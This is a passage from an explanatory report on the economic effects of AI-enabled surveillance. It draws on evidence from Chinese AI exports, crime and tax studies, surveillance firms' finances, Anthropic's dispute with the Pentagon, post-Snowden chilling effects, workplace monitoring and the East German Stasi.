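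China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, after allowing for income, distance and trade in other technologies. American exports showed no such bias. Three of the 23 American firms in the data had announced bans on some sales, but the bans began only in 2018, and China's pattern was similar, though weaker, before then.

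Unrest also seems to affect when governments buy surveillance AI. In a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher, an autocracy or weak democracy was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import it from China. The lower estimate is not statistically significant at the 5% level, and the higher one, which controls for national trends, trade and income, is only just significant. Imports were not higher two years before the unrest or in the two years after it. The researchers found no similar pattern for mature democracies, for imports of American AI or for other advanced technologies from China.

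The trade study uses annual data, so it's hard to tell whether the unrest came before the purchase. In Chinese prefectures, the purchases came in the quarter after the unrest, which is better evidence that they were a reaction to it. The trade study also counts far more things as unrest, including investigations and expressions of disapproval, so its measure may partly reflect how much news a country attracts.

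Arms imports from China followed a similar pattern. Elections also tended to become less fair in countries that bought more Chinese AI during unrest. The researchers think the purchases and the decline may both result from governments trying to tighten control, and they don't claim that AI caused the decline. One of 21 heavier buyers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 lighter buyers, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five.

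The study provides little information about how much China earns from these exports, because the researchers know the price of only about 5% of the deals. Among the Chinese deals with known prices, the median was $22.5 million. If all 250 Chinese deals were worth that much, they would total about $5.6 billion over fourteen years. A few very large contracts could push the true total well above this, but it would still be small for an economy of China's size.

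## Whether gains in security and surveillance technology reach the whole economy

A police contract can help a firm release more software, but surveillance firms are a small part of any economy. For a country to grow richer from surveillance, people outside the industry must benefit too. They might gain from safer streets and better-enforced rules, or from technology and skills that spread from security firms to other businesses.

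### Cameras and crime

The best pooled evidence on crime concerns ordinary cameras. In *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention*, Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2019) combined 76 evaluations from four decades, mostly from Britain and the United States. Crime fell by about 13% in places with cameras compared with places without them.

Crime fell by about 37% in car parks but only 12% in residential areas, and the review found no significant effect on violent crime. Cameras worked better when staff actively watched the screens and when other security measures were also in place, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention*. Some of the 13% fall may therefore come from brighter lights or extra guards. Police also tend to install cameras where crime has recently been high, and crime often returns to a more normal level after a very bad year even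 without cameras.

3ie, an organisation that assesses research on social programmes, gives the review by Piza and colleagues a confidence rating of "low". But it was still the most recent pooled review when the Youth Endowment Fund's *CCTV Technical Report* (2023) surveyed the evidence.

A guard watching a car park is doing targeted monitoring, because the cameras cover one site for a stated reason and nobody needs to identify the drivers. So the largest measured benefit doesn't depend on mass surveillance. The review contains little about what happens when a government links thousands of cameras and uses AI to follow individuals between them.

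### Face recognition and crime

The broadest study of face recognition and crime is *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025). It follows 268 cities from 1997 to 2020 and uses difference-in-differences to compare cities that adopted the software at different times. Adoption was associated with lower rates of homicide and other serious violence, and the study found no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent crime.

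Violence fell most in cities that adopted the software early, even though early software was much less accurate. In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, about 4% of searches failed in 2014, compared with 0.2% in 2018. Early adopters had more years to learn to use the software, which may explain the pattern. They may also have had richer or better-run police departments, where violence would have fallen faster anyway.

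Staggered adoption can also bias the estimate. The usual calculation partly compares late adopters with cities that already have the software. If the software's effect grows over time, outcomes in those cities are still changing because of it, so they don't show what would have happened in the late adopters without the software. The bias can make a real effect look too small or even reverse its sign.

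In a student thesis, Gao compared Chicago with Milwaukee after Chicago's police adopted face recognition in 2013. Adoption was linked to lower vehicle theft but not to changes in seven other types of crime, including homicide, assault and robbery. Even if the software had no effect, eight independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one apparent effect about a third of the time.

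London had 97 murders in 2025, its lowest rate per head ever, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. The police say that live face recognition, which checks the faces of passers-by against a list of wanted people, helped bring the rate down. In Detroit, police cut their face recognition searches from about 100 in 2023 to 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, following a legal settlement, BridgeDetroit reports. Yet homicides there fell from 252 in 2023 to 203 in 2024. Detroit's drop doesn't show that the software was useless, because murder was falling across much of the United States at the time, but London's low murder rate is no better as evidence that it worked.

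Searching a database of police photographs for one robbery suspect is close to targeted monitoring, but live face recognition on a busy street is mass surveillance while it runs, because it scans everyone who walks past.

### Taxes, fraud and contracts

Studies of tax collection have found larger effects. Peru required successive groups of firms to issue electronic invoices that the tax authority could check. *Digitalization to improve tax compliance* (Bellon, Dabla-Norris and colleagues, 2022) found that firms' reported sales, purchases and value added rose by more than 5% in the first year.

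The Brazilian state of São Paulo offered shoppers rebates and lottery prizes for asking for receipts with their taxpayer number on them. *Consumers as Tax Auditors* (Naritomi, 2019) found that reported revenue rose by at least 21% over four years. Tax revenue rose by 9.3% after subtracting the cost of the rewards.

Neither scheme needed cameras or AI that tracks people. Peru's scheme collected data by default, but the data covered firms' sales. São Paulo's came closer to mass surveillance because it recorded what named people bought, although shoppers could choose not to give their number.

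A shop that declares sales it used to hide hasn't produced any more than before, and the extra tax moves money from its owner to the state. The country becomes richer only if the government spends the money well, or if honest firms win business from rivals that used to undercut them by evading tax.

To detect fraud, banks screen every customer's card payments, because they can't know in advance which card a thief will use. But they need only payment records for this, not information about what their customers read or whom they meet.

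Courts need even less data to enforce contracts. China's Supreme People's Court publishes a list of people who have defied court judgments, many over unpaid debts, and stops them from buying air and high-speed rail tickets. This monitoring is targeted because a court has already named the debtor. The list may benefit lenders, but it would work just as well without street cameras.

Benefits like these raise income once but have little effect on how fast it grows afterwards. If crime cost a country 2% of its GDP (an invented figure) and cameras cut all crime by 13%, GDP would be 0.26% higher, before subtracting the cost of the cameras. An economy growing by 2% a year gains that much in about seven weeks. For income to grow faster year after year, surveillance would have to help people produce new ideas.

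### Spillovers and crowding out

Military research has often led to civilian products, so it is a useful comparison for surveillance. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) asked whether firms spend more or less of their own money on research when government research funding rises. They studied individual firms in France and industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

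Governments may fund research in industries that already look promising, which would make public funding seem more effective than it is. To avoid this bias, Moretti and colleagues used predicted defence research spending as an instrumental variable. Military budgets depend largely on wars and threats, and some industries, such as aerospace, always receive a larger share than others. When a new threat raises the whole budget, aerospace gets more research funding whether or not its prospects have improved.

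A 10% increase in government-funded research led to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded research, according to Moretti and colleagues. ITIF (2019), an American think tank, summarised an early draft of their study and gave a figure of 4.3% for defence research alone. Public money seems to have attracted private money, an effect economists call "crowding in". The extra private research also raised productivity.

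These percentages amount to more dollars in industries where firms already spend more on research. Suppose the government pays for $100 million of research in an industry and firms pay for $300 million. Another $10 million from the government would lead firms to add $15 million to $18 million. If the firms had been paying for only $50 million, they would add no more than $3 million.

Surveillance may benefit the rest of the economy less than defence research does. A research grant pays for work with an uncertain outcome, while a police contract usually pays for a system that already works or nearly works. Defence research also covers materials, engines and computing, which have uses in many industries, while face recognition has fewer uses.

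The defence study can't rule out crowding out across the whole economy either, because it measures private research only in the industries and firms that received public money. If a defence project hires a chemist away from a drug company, the drug company's lost work is in another industry, so the study could miss it.

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, gives a reason to expect such losses. A country can't train many more researchers in a year or two, so part of any new public research money goes to higher pay for existing researchers. Other employers then have to pay more for the same people. Goolsbee estimated that studies that ignore this may overstate the benefits of public research spending by 30% to 50%.

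Some benefits also reach other countries. Moretti and colleagues found that government-funded research in one country increased private research in the same industry in other countries. If surveillance research has the same effect, a country that avoids mass surveillance could still use some of the technology that others develop for mass surveillance.

### How large China's security spending is

China spent about 1.38 trillion yuan on public security in 2020, Nikkei Asia reported in 2022. That was about 5.6% of the government's general budget and 1.4% of GDP. Governments in the European Union spend about 1.7% of GDP on public order and safety. The two categories differ, and some Chinese surveillance projects are probably in other budgets, but these figures aren't evidence that security takes up an unusually large share of China's economy.

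Much of the money pays for police officers, courts and prisons. If a tenth of it bought surveillance technology, that would equal about 0.14% of GDP. If each yuan of that spending added or displaced half a yuan of output elsewhere, the gain or loss would be 0.07% of GDP. The industry's direct effect on national income is therefore likely to be small either way, and even a slight change in how freely the rest of the population works and invents could outweigh it.

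### What became of the surveillance firms

Chinese commentators called SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and CloudWalk the country's four "AI dragons". All four became known for face recognition. Only SenseTime and CloudWalk have listed on a stock exchange, according to TMTPost's *商汤的6亿利润，从哪来？*. In 2021, Yitu withdrew its application to list in Shanghai, and Megvii did the same in 2024.

Work for the police gave these firms data and revenue, but it also led to American sanctions that limited their access to foreign technology and money. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of American technology to SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and the camera manufacturer Hikvision because of their part in the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. In December 2021 the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in SenseTime, just before its shares went on sale in Hong Kong.

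SenseTime has since moved away from surveillance. In 2021 it earned about 46% of its 4.7 billion yuan of revenue from "smart city" products, which include camera systems for local authorities. In the first half of 2026 it earned 2.91 billion yuan, nearly 80% of it from generative AI, according to SenseTime (2026). TMTPost reports that 17% came from visual AI, which includes products for private customers.

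SenseTime also reported its first profit since listing, about 620 million yuan, but this came from outside its main business. TMTPost traces it to 2.13 billion yuan of other gains, mainly from the sale of subsidiaries and the rising value of investments. The company lost 386 million yuan on its adjusted measure, which leaves out some changes in value. It cut its staff from 6,113 at the end of 2021 to 2,472 at the end of 2025.

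Many of SenseTime's customers are slow to pay. Caixin's *商汤上半年营收扭亏 三年以上应收账款占比近五成* (2026) reports that 3.26 billion yuan, or 46% of what customers owed the company, had been owed for more than three years. Those debts date from before mid-2023, when city projects were a larger part of its business. Caixin doesn't identify the debtors, but local governments may owe much of the money. If so, SenseTime recorded some revenue from police and city contracts that it hadn't collected.

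Hikvision, which belongs to a state-controlled electronics group, has stayed profitable, but its annual reports show that profit fell by more than a quarter between 2021 and 2024. Revenue rose from 81 billion yuan to about 92 billion over the same period. Sales to Chinese public bodies fell from about 24% of revenue to 15%, so the revenue growth came from other customers.

Sanctions, competition among AI firms and a property slump that strained local government budgets all affected these companies at about the same time, so their accounts don't show how well they would have done with surveillance contracts alone. But the extra software releases that researchers found after police contracts did not make these firms leaders of China's AI industry.

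### Whether police video helps language models

Police video of streets might help an AI model to recognise traffic or crowds, but it would add little to the model's ability to write software or prove a theorem. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI firm, trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Street footage contains almost no text. Many newer models also learn from images and video, but they benefit most from varied material with descriptions, such as captioned pictures, and most street footage shows similar scenes.

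Language models also need large numbers of advanced chips and people who know how to use them. Police contracts can help pay for both, but so can investors and revenue from cloud computing and online advertising. American export controls make the chips harder for Chinese firms to get, and the surveillance firms came under sanctions earlier than most.

Most of China's leading language model firms did not grow out of police contracts. DeepSeek came from a hedge fund, and Alibaba built its Qwen models with the resources of its online shopping and cloud computing businesses. Zhipu grew out of a laboratory at Tsinghua University, and Moonshot AI's founder was an academic researcher. MiniMax is a partial exception because its founder, Yan Junjie, had been a vice-president at SenseTime.

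MiniMax might therefore count as a spillover from surveillance, since SenseTime gave Yan experience of running a large AI research team. But if SenseTime had never existed, Yan might have gained similar experience at a search engine or a phone company. TMTPost reports that by August 2026 investors valued SenseTime at about 60% as much as MiniMax, although SenseTime's revenue was about 3.5 times as large. An investor told TMTPost that this was because investors judged MiniMax on its growth and SenseTime on its efficiency.

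SenseTime may also help China's AI industry through its data centres, which TMTPost says serve four outside developers of large models. But police footage contributed little to those data centres, and SenseTime funded much of its recent expansion with money raised from investors.

Technology now also flows from general AI to the police. The Decoder reported that local authorities in China are adding vision and language models to old cameras. In the 2010s, police data helped firms build commercial face recognition, but a police force can now buy a capable model that a firm trained for other purposes. If this continues, surveillance will become cheaper while contributing less to the AI industry. Video may be more useful for training robots, but fixed street cameras record little about how hands grip and move objects.

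### Palantir and government customers in the United States

Palantir sells software that joins and searches large databases. Its early customers included American intelligence agencies, and it now sells to armies, police forces, immigration authorities and ordinary companies. Its revenue rose by 96% to $2.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Gerut, *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*, 2026).

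Palantir still depends heavily on governments, but less than it did. Companies accounted for $1.168 billion of the quarter's revenue, according to 金融界's *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That leaves about $1.145 billion, or just under half, from governments. The growth rates imply that government revenue rose by about 80% in a year and commercial revenue more than doubled. In the United States, commercial revenue passed government revenue for the first time, according to Dina's *Palantir’s US commercial revenue tops government for the first time* (2026).

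Palantir seems to have reused skills and software from government work in products for companies, which would be an economy of scope. However, not all of its government revenue comes from surveillance, since armies also use its software to plan supplies and operations. The company credits its recent commercial growth in America to demand for its "sovereign AI" products. It is also unusually successful, so its record is weak evidence of how most other contractors fare.

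### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A government can also use its purchases to influence which uses of their models AI firms allow. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, supplied the US defence department under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and on 3 March Hegseth declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a supply chain risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

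A Pentagon spokesman said the department had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal, Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports. Officials argued that the armed forces, not a supplier, should decide how to use the technology within the law. But the law leaves room for disagreement about what counts as mass surveillance. The Pentagon's definition of mass domestic surveillance excludes bulk purchases of Americans' data from commercial brokers, Just Security pointed out.

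Guariglia (2026) points out in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that contracts are a weak way to limit surveillance because, without privacy protections in law, the limits depend on the decisions of private companies. Another supplier can also take a company's place. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made a deal with the Pentagon hours after the government acted against Anthropic, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

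Two courts have since ruled differently. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the company's exclusion under a separate procurement law. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable for military operations. The dissenting judge said that openly enforcing contract restrictions was not the kind of risk the law covers. Lin's ruling remained in effect.

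The economic cost of the exclusion is hard to judge. In an earlier order, the appeals court described the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But some other AI firms that hope to sell to the government may see what happened to Anthropic and drop similar limits before anyone asks them to. The department also has fewer suppliers to choose from.

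Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request.

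## How being watched changes what people read, write and try

Because the surveillance industry is small, the effect of surveillance on growth depends largely on how everyone else behaves. Most people do nothing a government would want to stop. But they may not know which harmless acts a surveillance system will flag as suspicious, so the safest response is to avoid anything that resembles a forbidden act.

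A student writing about a historical bombing might want to look up how the bomb worked. The search is legal, but someone planning a bombing might make the same one. The student can't tell who will see it, how software will score it or whether it will come up years later in a visa application. The student would lose almost nothing by skipping the search, and so might pick another topic.

### Why unusual ideas suffer most

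A cautious person does something only if b > p × L, where b is the benefit to them, p is their estimate of the chance that it will get them into trouble, and L is how much that trouble would harm them.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a chemist would lose $20,000 in time and legal fees if the police took an interest in their reading. Reading about a common plastic carries a one-in-a-million risk of this, an expected cost of two cents, while reading about a pesticide that resembles a nerve agent carries a one-in-a-thousand risk, an expected cost of $20.

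The pesticide idea has a one-in-10,000 chance of leading to a product worth $1 million, so it is worth $100 on average. The chemist would receive only a tenth of that, or $10, and therefore gives up the idea to avoid an expected cost of $20.

Unusual ideas do badly in this calculation for two reasons. Software that looks for departures from normal behaviour will flag them more often, which raises p. And when a new idea succeeds, most of the benefit usually goes to other people, which keeps b low.

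The chemist's decision depends on their own estimate of p, which may be far from the true value. Clear rules would lower that estimate, as would software that could reliably tell a chemist from a poisoner, if chemists trusted it. AI could therefore make each act less risky for innocent people while examining far more of what they do.

People the authorities already suspect have reason to expect a higher p than others. O'Neal (2015) reviews studies of the surveillance of Americans after the September 2001 attacks and reports that certain groups substantially changed how they worked and lived.

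### Google searches after the Snowden leaks

On 6 June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a programme through which the agency collected data from Google, Microsoft and other companies. PRISM had been running for years, so the leaks changed what people knew about surveillance without changing how much of it there was.

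Marthews and Tucker (2015), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, used the leaks to test whether people became more careful. They collected weekly Google data on 282 search terms in the United States and ten of its trading partners throughout 2013. Some terms came from a list that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media, some were embarrassing, and the rest were among Google's top searches of the year. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to get someone into trouble with the government, with a friend and so on. The researchers then estimated this equation:

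Vᵢⱼₜ = β(Sᵢ × Afterₜ) + γᵢ + θⱼ + δₜ + εᵢⱼₜ

Vᵢⱼₜ is the popularity of search term i in country j in week t, Sᵢ is how sensitive the term is, and Afterₜ equals 1 after the leaks began. γᵢ and θⱼ remove lasting differences between terms and between countries, and δₜ removes anything that affected all searches in a given week. β therefore measures how much further the popularity of sensitive terms fell than that of other terms.

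Terms with an above-average risk of getting someone in trouble with the government fell by about 2.1 points relative to the rest, on an index that averaged 13.3. The fall was 3.3 points in the United States and 1.9 elsewhere. The researchers found no effect when they repeated the test on 2012 data, as if the leaks had come a year earlier, so the time of year probably doesn't explain the result.

The size of the effect is less clear. Marthews and Tucker describe it as roughly 10%, but 2.1 points is about 16% of the average. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, cites their paper for a fall of 5%. Google's index runs from 0 to 100 and doesn't show how many searches were lost. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called one news report of the research "a wild exaggeration" because searches had fallen only slightly. It also described a change only in the United States, whereas the 2015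 version of Marthews and Tucker's paper found falls in other countries too.

The comparison group may have exaggerated the fall. Google compiled its list of top searches in December 2013, so the list probably included terms that had become popular in the second half of the year. Testing the same terms in 2012 would not reveal this problem. But the American result was nearly as large when the researchers used only the five weeks before and after the first leak, which leaves less time for other terms to become popular and distort it.

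The label "sensitive" also overstates how risky raters found these terms. A term could count as high-risk even when most raters saw little danger in it. The average term scored only 1.55 out of 5 for risk of trouble with the government, and even those on the Homeland Security list, which includes "agriculture", averaged 1.62.

Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* says the dip in Google searches lasted only a few months. The 2015 figures don't fit this well. For each extra point of government trouble, American searches fell by 2.0 index points in the first five weeks and by 2.2 over the rest of the year. If searches had recovered by the autumn, the second figure should have been much smaller. The data stop at the end of 2013, so they can't show what happened later.

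Some people may have moved their searches from Google to other search engines. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises more privacy, still had only 0.4% of Google's traffic at the end of 2013. Marthews and Tucker treat that as negligible, but sensitive searches are a tiny part of Google's traffic too, so even a small rival could have taken many of them.

People outside the United States also cut back on searches that might embarrass them in front of a friend, but Americans did not. This suggests that foreigners trusted an American company less after the leaks. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, 56% of members outside the United States said they had become less likely to use an American cloud service. A country's technology firms can therefore lose foreign customers because of surveillance, although people don't always switch when they say they will.

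### Wikipedia articles about terrorism

Penney, a legal scholar, studied traffic to 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched Homeland Security's terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "nuclear enrichment". Readers viewed them more than 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014. Average monthly views fell 19%, from about 2.78 million before June 2013 to 2.25 million afterwards.

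A simple average can't separate a sudden drop from a gradual decline, so Penney used an interrupted time series, which fits one line to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

Vₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Aₜ + β₃Pₜ + εₜ

Vₜ is total views in month t, Aₜ equals 1 after the leaks, and Pₜ is the number of months since then. β₂ measures the sudden change in June 2013, and β₃ measures how much the later trend differs from the earlier one. The table shows the sudden changes for several groups of articles.

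| Articles | Fall in June 2013 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 on terrorism | 34% | Yes |
| The same, without "Hamas" | 24% | Yes |
| The 30 most sensitive on terrorism | 26% | Yes |
| Domestic security agencies and related topics | 19% | No |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges | 2% | No |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | Yes |

Wikipedia as a whole lost 15% of its views that month, so only about ten percentage points of the fall in views of terrorism articles need a separate explanation. Views of articles on domestic security, a closer comparison, fell by almost as much as views of the terrorism articles. Penney points out that the fall for domestic security articles was not statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that the two groups differed. The gap is wider in a version of the analysis that allows for correlation between one month's views and the next,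 where views fell 25% for terrorism articles and 7% for domestic security articles.

Another problem is that news events affect how many people read these articles. Views of the "Hamas" article soared during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014, which is why Penney removed it. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 also put terrorism in the news just before the leaks. If the bombing led people to read these articles, some of the later fall in views was just interest returning to normal.

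The evidence for a lasting effect depends on excluding that one article, "Hamas". When it is included, the trend in views after the leaks was not significantly different from the trend before. When it is excluded, views rose by about 41,000 a month before the leaks and fell by about 26,000 a month afterwards, until the data ended fourteen months later. Excluding the article is reasonable because a war explains its peaks, but the lasting effect is less certain than the initial drop because it depends on that choice.

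Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly below the midpoint. A minority may account for most of the avoidance.

### How worried people were

Preibusch's *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* found little sign that Americans became more interested in protecting their privacy. The share of Bing users searching for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points in the week after Snowden's first leak, while the share searching for the British royal baby rose by 1.5 points on the day of his birth that July. Use of Tor, which hides what people do online, rose by up to 10% for a few weeks, but that was only about 15,000 extra American users.

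These results are consistent with the fall in sensitive searches. A slightly nervous person would skip a sensitive search but wouldn't install Tor, which takes time and some skill. The results do suggest that few people were badly frightened.

In *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017), Marthews and Tucker discuss why mass surveillance might deter people less than older methods. A driver may panic on seeing a parked police car yet care little about a programme that collects everybody's data, because the car suggests that the police are interested in them personally. Marthews and Tucker still conclude that the leaks had a meaningful chilling effect. AI could make the two kinds of surveillance feel more alike, since a system that monitors everyone can also send a personal warning.

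Professional writers seem to have reacted more than the public. In a November 2013 survey by PEN, an American writers' organisation, 28% of the members who replied said they had censored themselves because of the leaks. Worried writers may have been more likely to reply, though, and the survey didn't measure what members left unwritten.

Repression can also make people more curious. When arrests of online activists in Saudi Arabia became public, Google searches for their names increased significantly, according to research cited in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*.

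### Hidden improvements in a phone factory

Workplace evidence bears more directly on invention, because researchers can measure what people produce as well as what they avoid. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied a factory in southern China, then the world's second largest maker of mobile phones. Managers could see clearly across factory floors as long as several football pitches, and coloured hats showed each person's role.

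Three Chinese-born students took jobs on the assembly lines without telling their colleagues they were researchers. They found that workers put effort into hiding some of what they did from managers, and that privacy helped workers experiment and depart from the official method in ways that raised output. Older factory studies describe similar behaviour among managers. In one, when superiors ordered surprise inspections, managers phoned ahead with the time and route.

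Bernstein then ran a five-month experiment in which curtains hid a few production lines from the rest of the floor. Output on those lines rose by about 10% to 15%. The effect of novelty would probably have worn off over five months, so the curtains themselves seem to have helped. With so few lines, however, the exact figure might not hold in other factories.

The experiment complicates the idea that surveillance speeds up small improvements and harms only radical ones. The workers' tricks were small improvements, and they flourished when managers couldn't see them. Managers could still count every finished phone, and workers could still see one another, so the experiment is evidence against managers watching how people work but not against checking their output.

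Bernstein's later article *The Transparency Trap* (Harvard Business Review, 2014) reports that employees in very open workplaces hide any unusual conduct to avoid having to explain it, and sometimes stop experimenting altogether. Hiding an improvement prevents colleagues from copying it, but stopping experimentation is worse because then not even the worker benefits.

### Routine work and creative work

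Monitoring can raise effort when everybody knows what good work looks like. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) studied sensors that recorded whether staff in 71 hospital units cleaned their hands. Compliance rose sharply at first, but the gain gradually shrank. In hospitals that stopped monitoring, compliance fell below its original level, perhaps because staff had come to rely on the sensors rather than habit.

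Across many kinds of work, electronic monitoring has no average benefit for performance. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) pooled 70 samples in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior*. They found a correlation of −0.01 between monitoring and performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with stress was 0.11, which means monitored workers were slightly more stressed. The near-zero average for performance could hide gains in simple jobs and losses in complicated ones.

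A 1979 experiment suggests why creative work might suffer. In *Effects of external evaluation on artistic creativity*, the psychologist Teresa Amabile asked 95 students to make collages, which artists then judged. Students who expected to be judged made less creative collages than those who didn't, unless Amabile had told them exactly what the judges would look for. Students who knew the criteria did better than the others. People can evidently meet a standard once they know it, but nobody can tell inventors in advance exactly what to invent.

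### When the watcher is an AI

People also try to guess how an AI system will judge them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with more than 13,000 participants. Those who thought an AI would assess them presented themselves as more analytical, and as less intuitive and emotional, than those who expected a human assessor. They believed that an AI would give more weight to analysis. If millions of people make the same guess about the same system, they will present themselves to it in more similar ways, even if the guess is wrong.

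In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) asked participants to think of ideas for a theme park while either a person or an AI appeared to monitor them. Participants produced fewer ideas and complained more about the monitoring when they thought the monitor was an AI. But the monitor also told them during the task to try harder, so the experiment didn't test the effect of being watched on its own. A few minutes of brainstorming is also very different from years of research.

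Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (2026) reports that US agencies increasingly use AI to monitor the social media accounts of protesters, students and journalists. The group campaigns against this monitoring. Students and journalists are a small part of the population but produce or spread a larger share of its new ideas.

### Schneier and Penney's warning

In July 2026 Penney and the security expert Bruce Schneier argued in *AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, first published in The Guardian, that AI surveillance will do far more damage than earlier kinds. They expect systems that detect every minor offence, from littering to jaywalking, and fine the offender at once. They say that surveillance, personalisation, uncertainty and authority each make people conform more, and that the effects add up. They predict that if AI combines all four, "dissent, creativity and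 innovation become increasingly rare".

The evidence that being watched changes people's behavior is stronger than the evidence that the change is large. People probably avoided some sensitive topics after the Snowden leaks, and factory workers improved their methods more when hidden from managers. But the falls in searches and page views were modest, and the leaks didn't stop most people from looking up even the most sensitive subjects.

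Schneier and Penney also say that AI surveillance has no real historical precursor, and that even East Germany's network looks archaic beside it. If they are right, studies of earlier surveillance may understate the harm and can't be used to estimate its size. The effect could also be smaller than they fear if people get used to the new systems.

Their imagined system also doesn't fit well with their explanation of why people conform. If a system told offenders immediately what they had done wrong, everyone would soon learn the limits. In the earlier calculation, p would fall for harmless acts and rise for forbidden ones. A secret system with vague rules, which might use a record years later, would probably deter lawful behaviour more.

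Their argument about social change depends more on enforcement than on fear. Same-sex relationships and recreational cannabis were once illegal and widely considered immoral. Public opinion changed partly because people broke the law and others saw the results. The public would have seen much less if the police had caught everyone. This reasoning is persuasive and applies to any practice that people have to try before others will accept it.

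Even without such experiments, a country can change its laws after public debate, or after seeing what happened in a country that changed its laws first. Schneier and Penney therefore go too far when they conclude that social progress becomes "impossible" to the extent that surveillance chills the experiments. These other routes are slower and depend on free speech, so they would be weakest in countries that combined surveillance with censorship.

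The effect on innovation has to be argued separately, because most technical experiments are legal. Automatic fines for jaywalking wouldn't stop an engineer from testing a new battery. But automatic enforcement could hinder inventions that begin in legal grey areas, such as an unlicensed drone flight. It could also hinder innovation if caution spread from people's private lives to their work, though none of the studies of searches or page views tests this.

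### Avoided searches and lost inventions

Suppose, again with invented figures, that surveillance prevents 1,000 searches. Perhaps 900 would only have satisfied curiosity, and in another 90 cases the person finds the same information in a book or from a colleague. The other ten people miss something they might have used, and probably none of them would have invented anything. But if one of them would have, that loss could matter more than the other 999 searches combined. One can therefore infer almost nothing about the number or value of missing inventions from a fall in searches.

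The topics make the connection even weaker, because few inventors need to read about suicide attacks, though some need to know about uranium enrichment or explosives. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* argues more broadly that authoritarian control limits scientists' creativity, but most of the research it cites for this is about authoritarian institutions as a whole rather than surveillance alone.

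A better study would follow the same scientists or firms before and after surveillance increased, and count their patents, papers or new products. The Snowden leaks are poorly suited to this because they reached everyone at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. East Germany allows a better comparison because the secret police watched some districts much more closely than others.

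## What East Germany's secret police did to trust and enterprise

In the 1980s, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi, had about 85,000 employees and 142,000 unofficial informers, roughly one informer for every 120 inhabitants. Informers kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) tests whether people from heavily watched counties trusted others less and earned less in the two decades after reunification in 1990.

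### How the network worked

Stasi officers chose their informers and usually turned volunteers away. Some recruits believed in socialism, and others hoped for help with their careers. Each informer regularly met an officer in secret to report suspicious behaviour.

A bad report could damage someone's life without a trial. Students lost the chance to go to university, and workers missed promotions or lost their jobs. Relatives of dissidents often got into trouble too. The Stasi also spread rumours that contained just enough truth to discredit their target.

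Historical accounts suggest that most people knew about the network but couldn't tell who belonged to it. Historians disagree about how much suspicion this caused. *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2015), an earlier draft of the same study, cites Wolle, who describes a deeply torn society, and Gieseke, who argues that the Stasi was barely able to intrude into family life.

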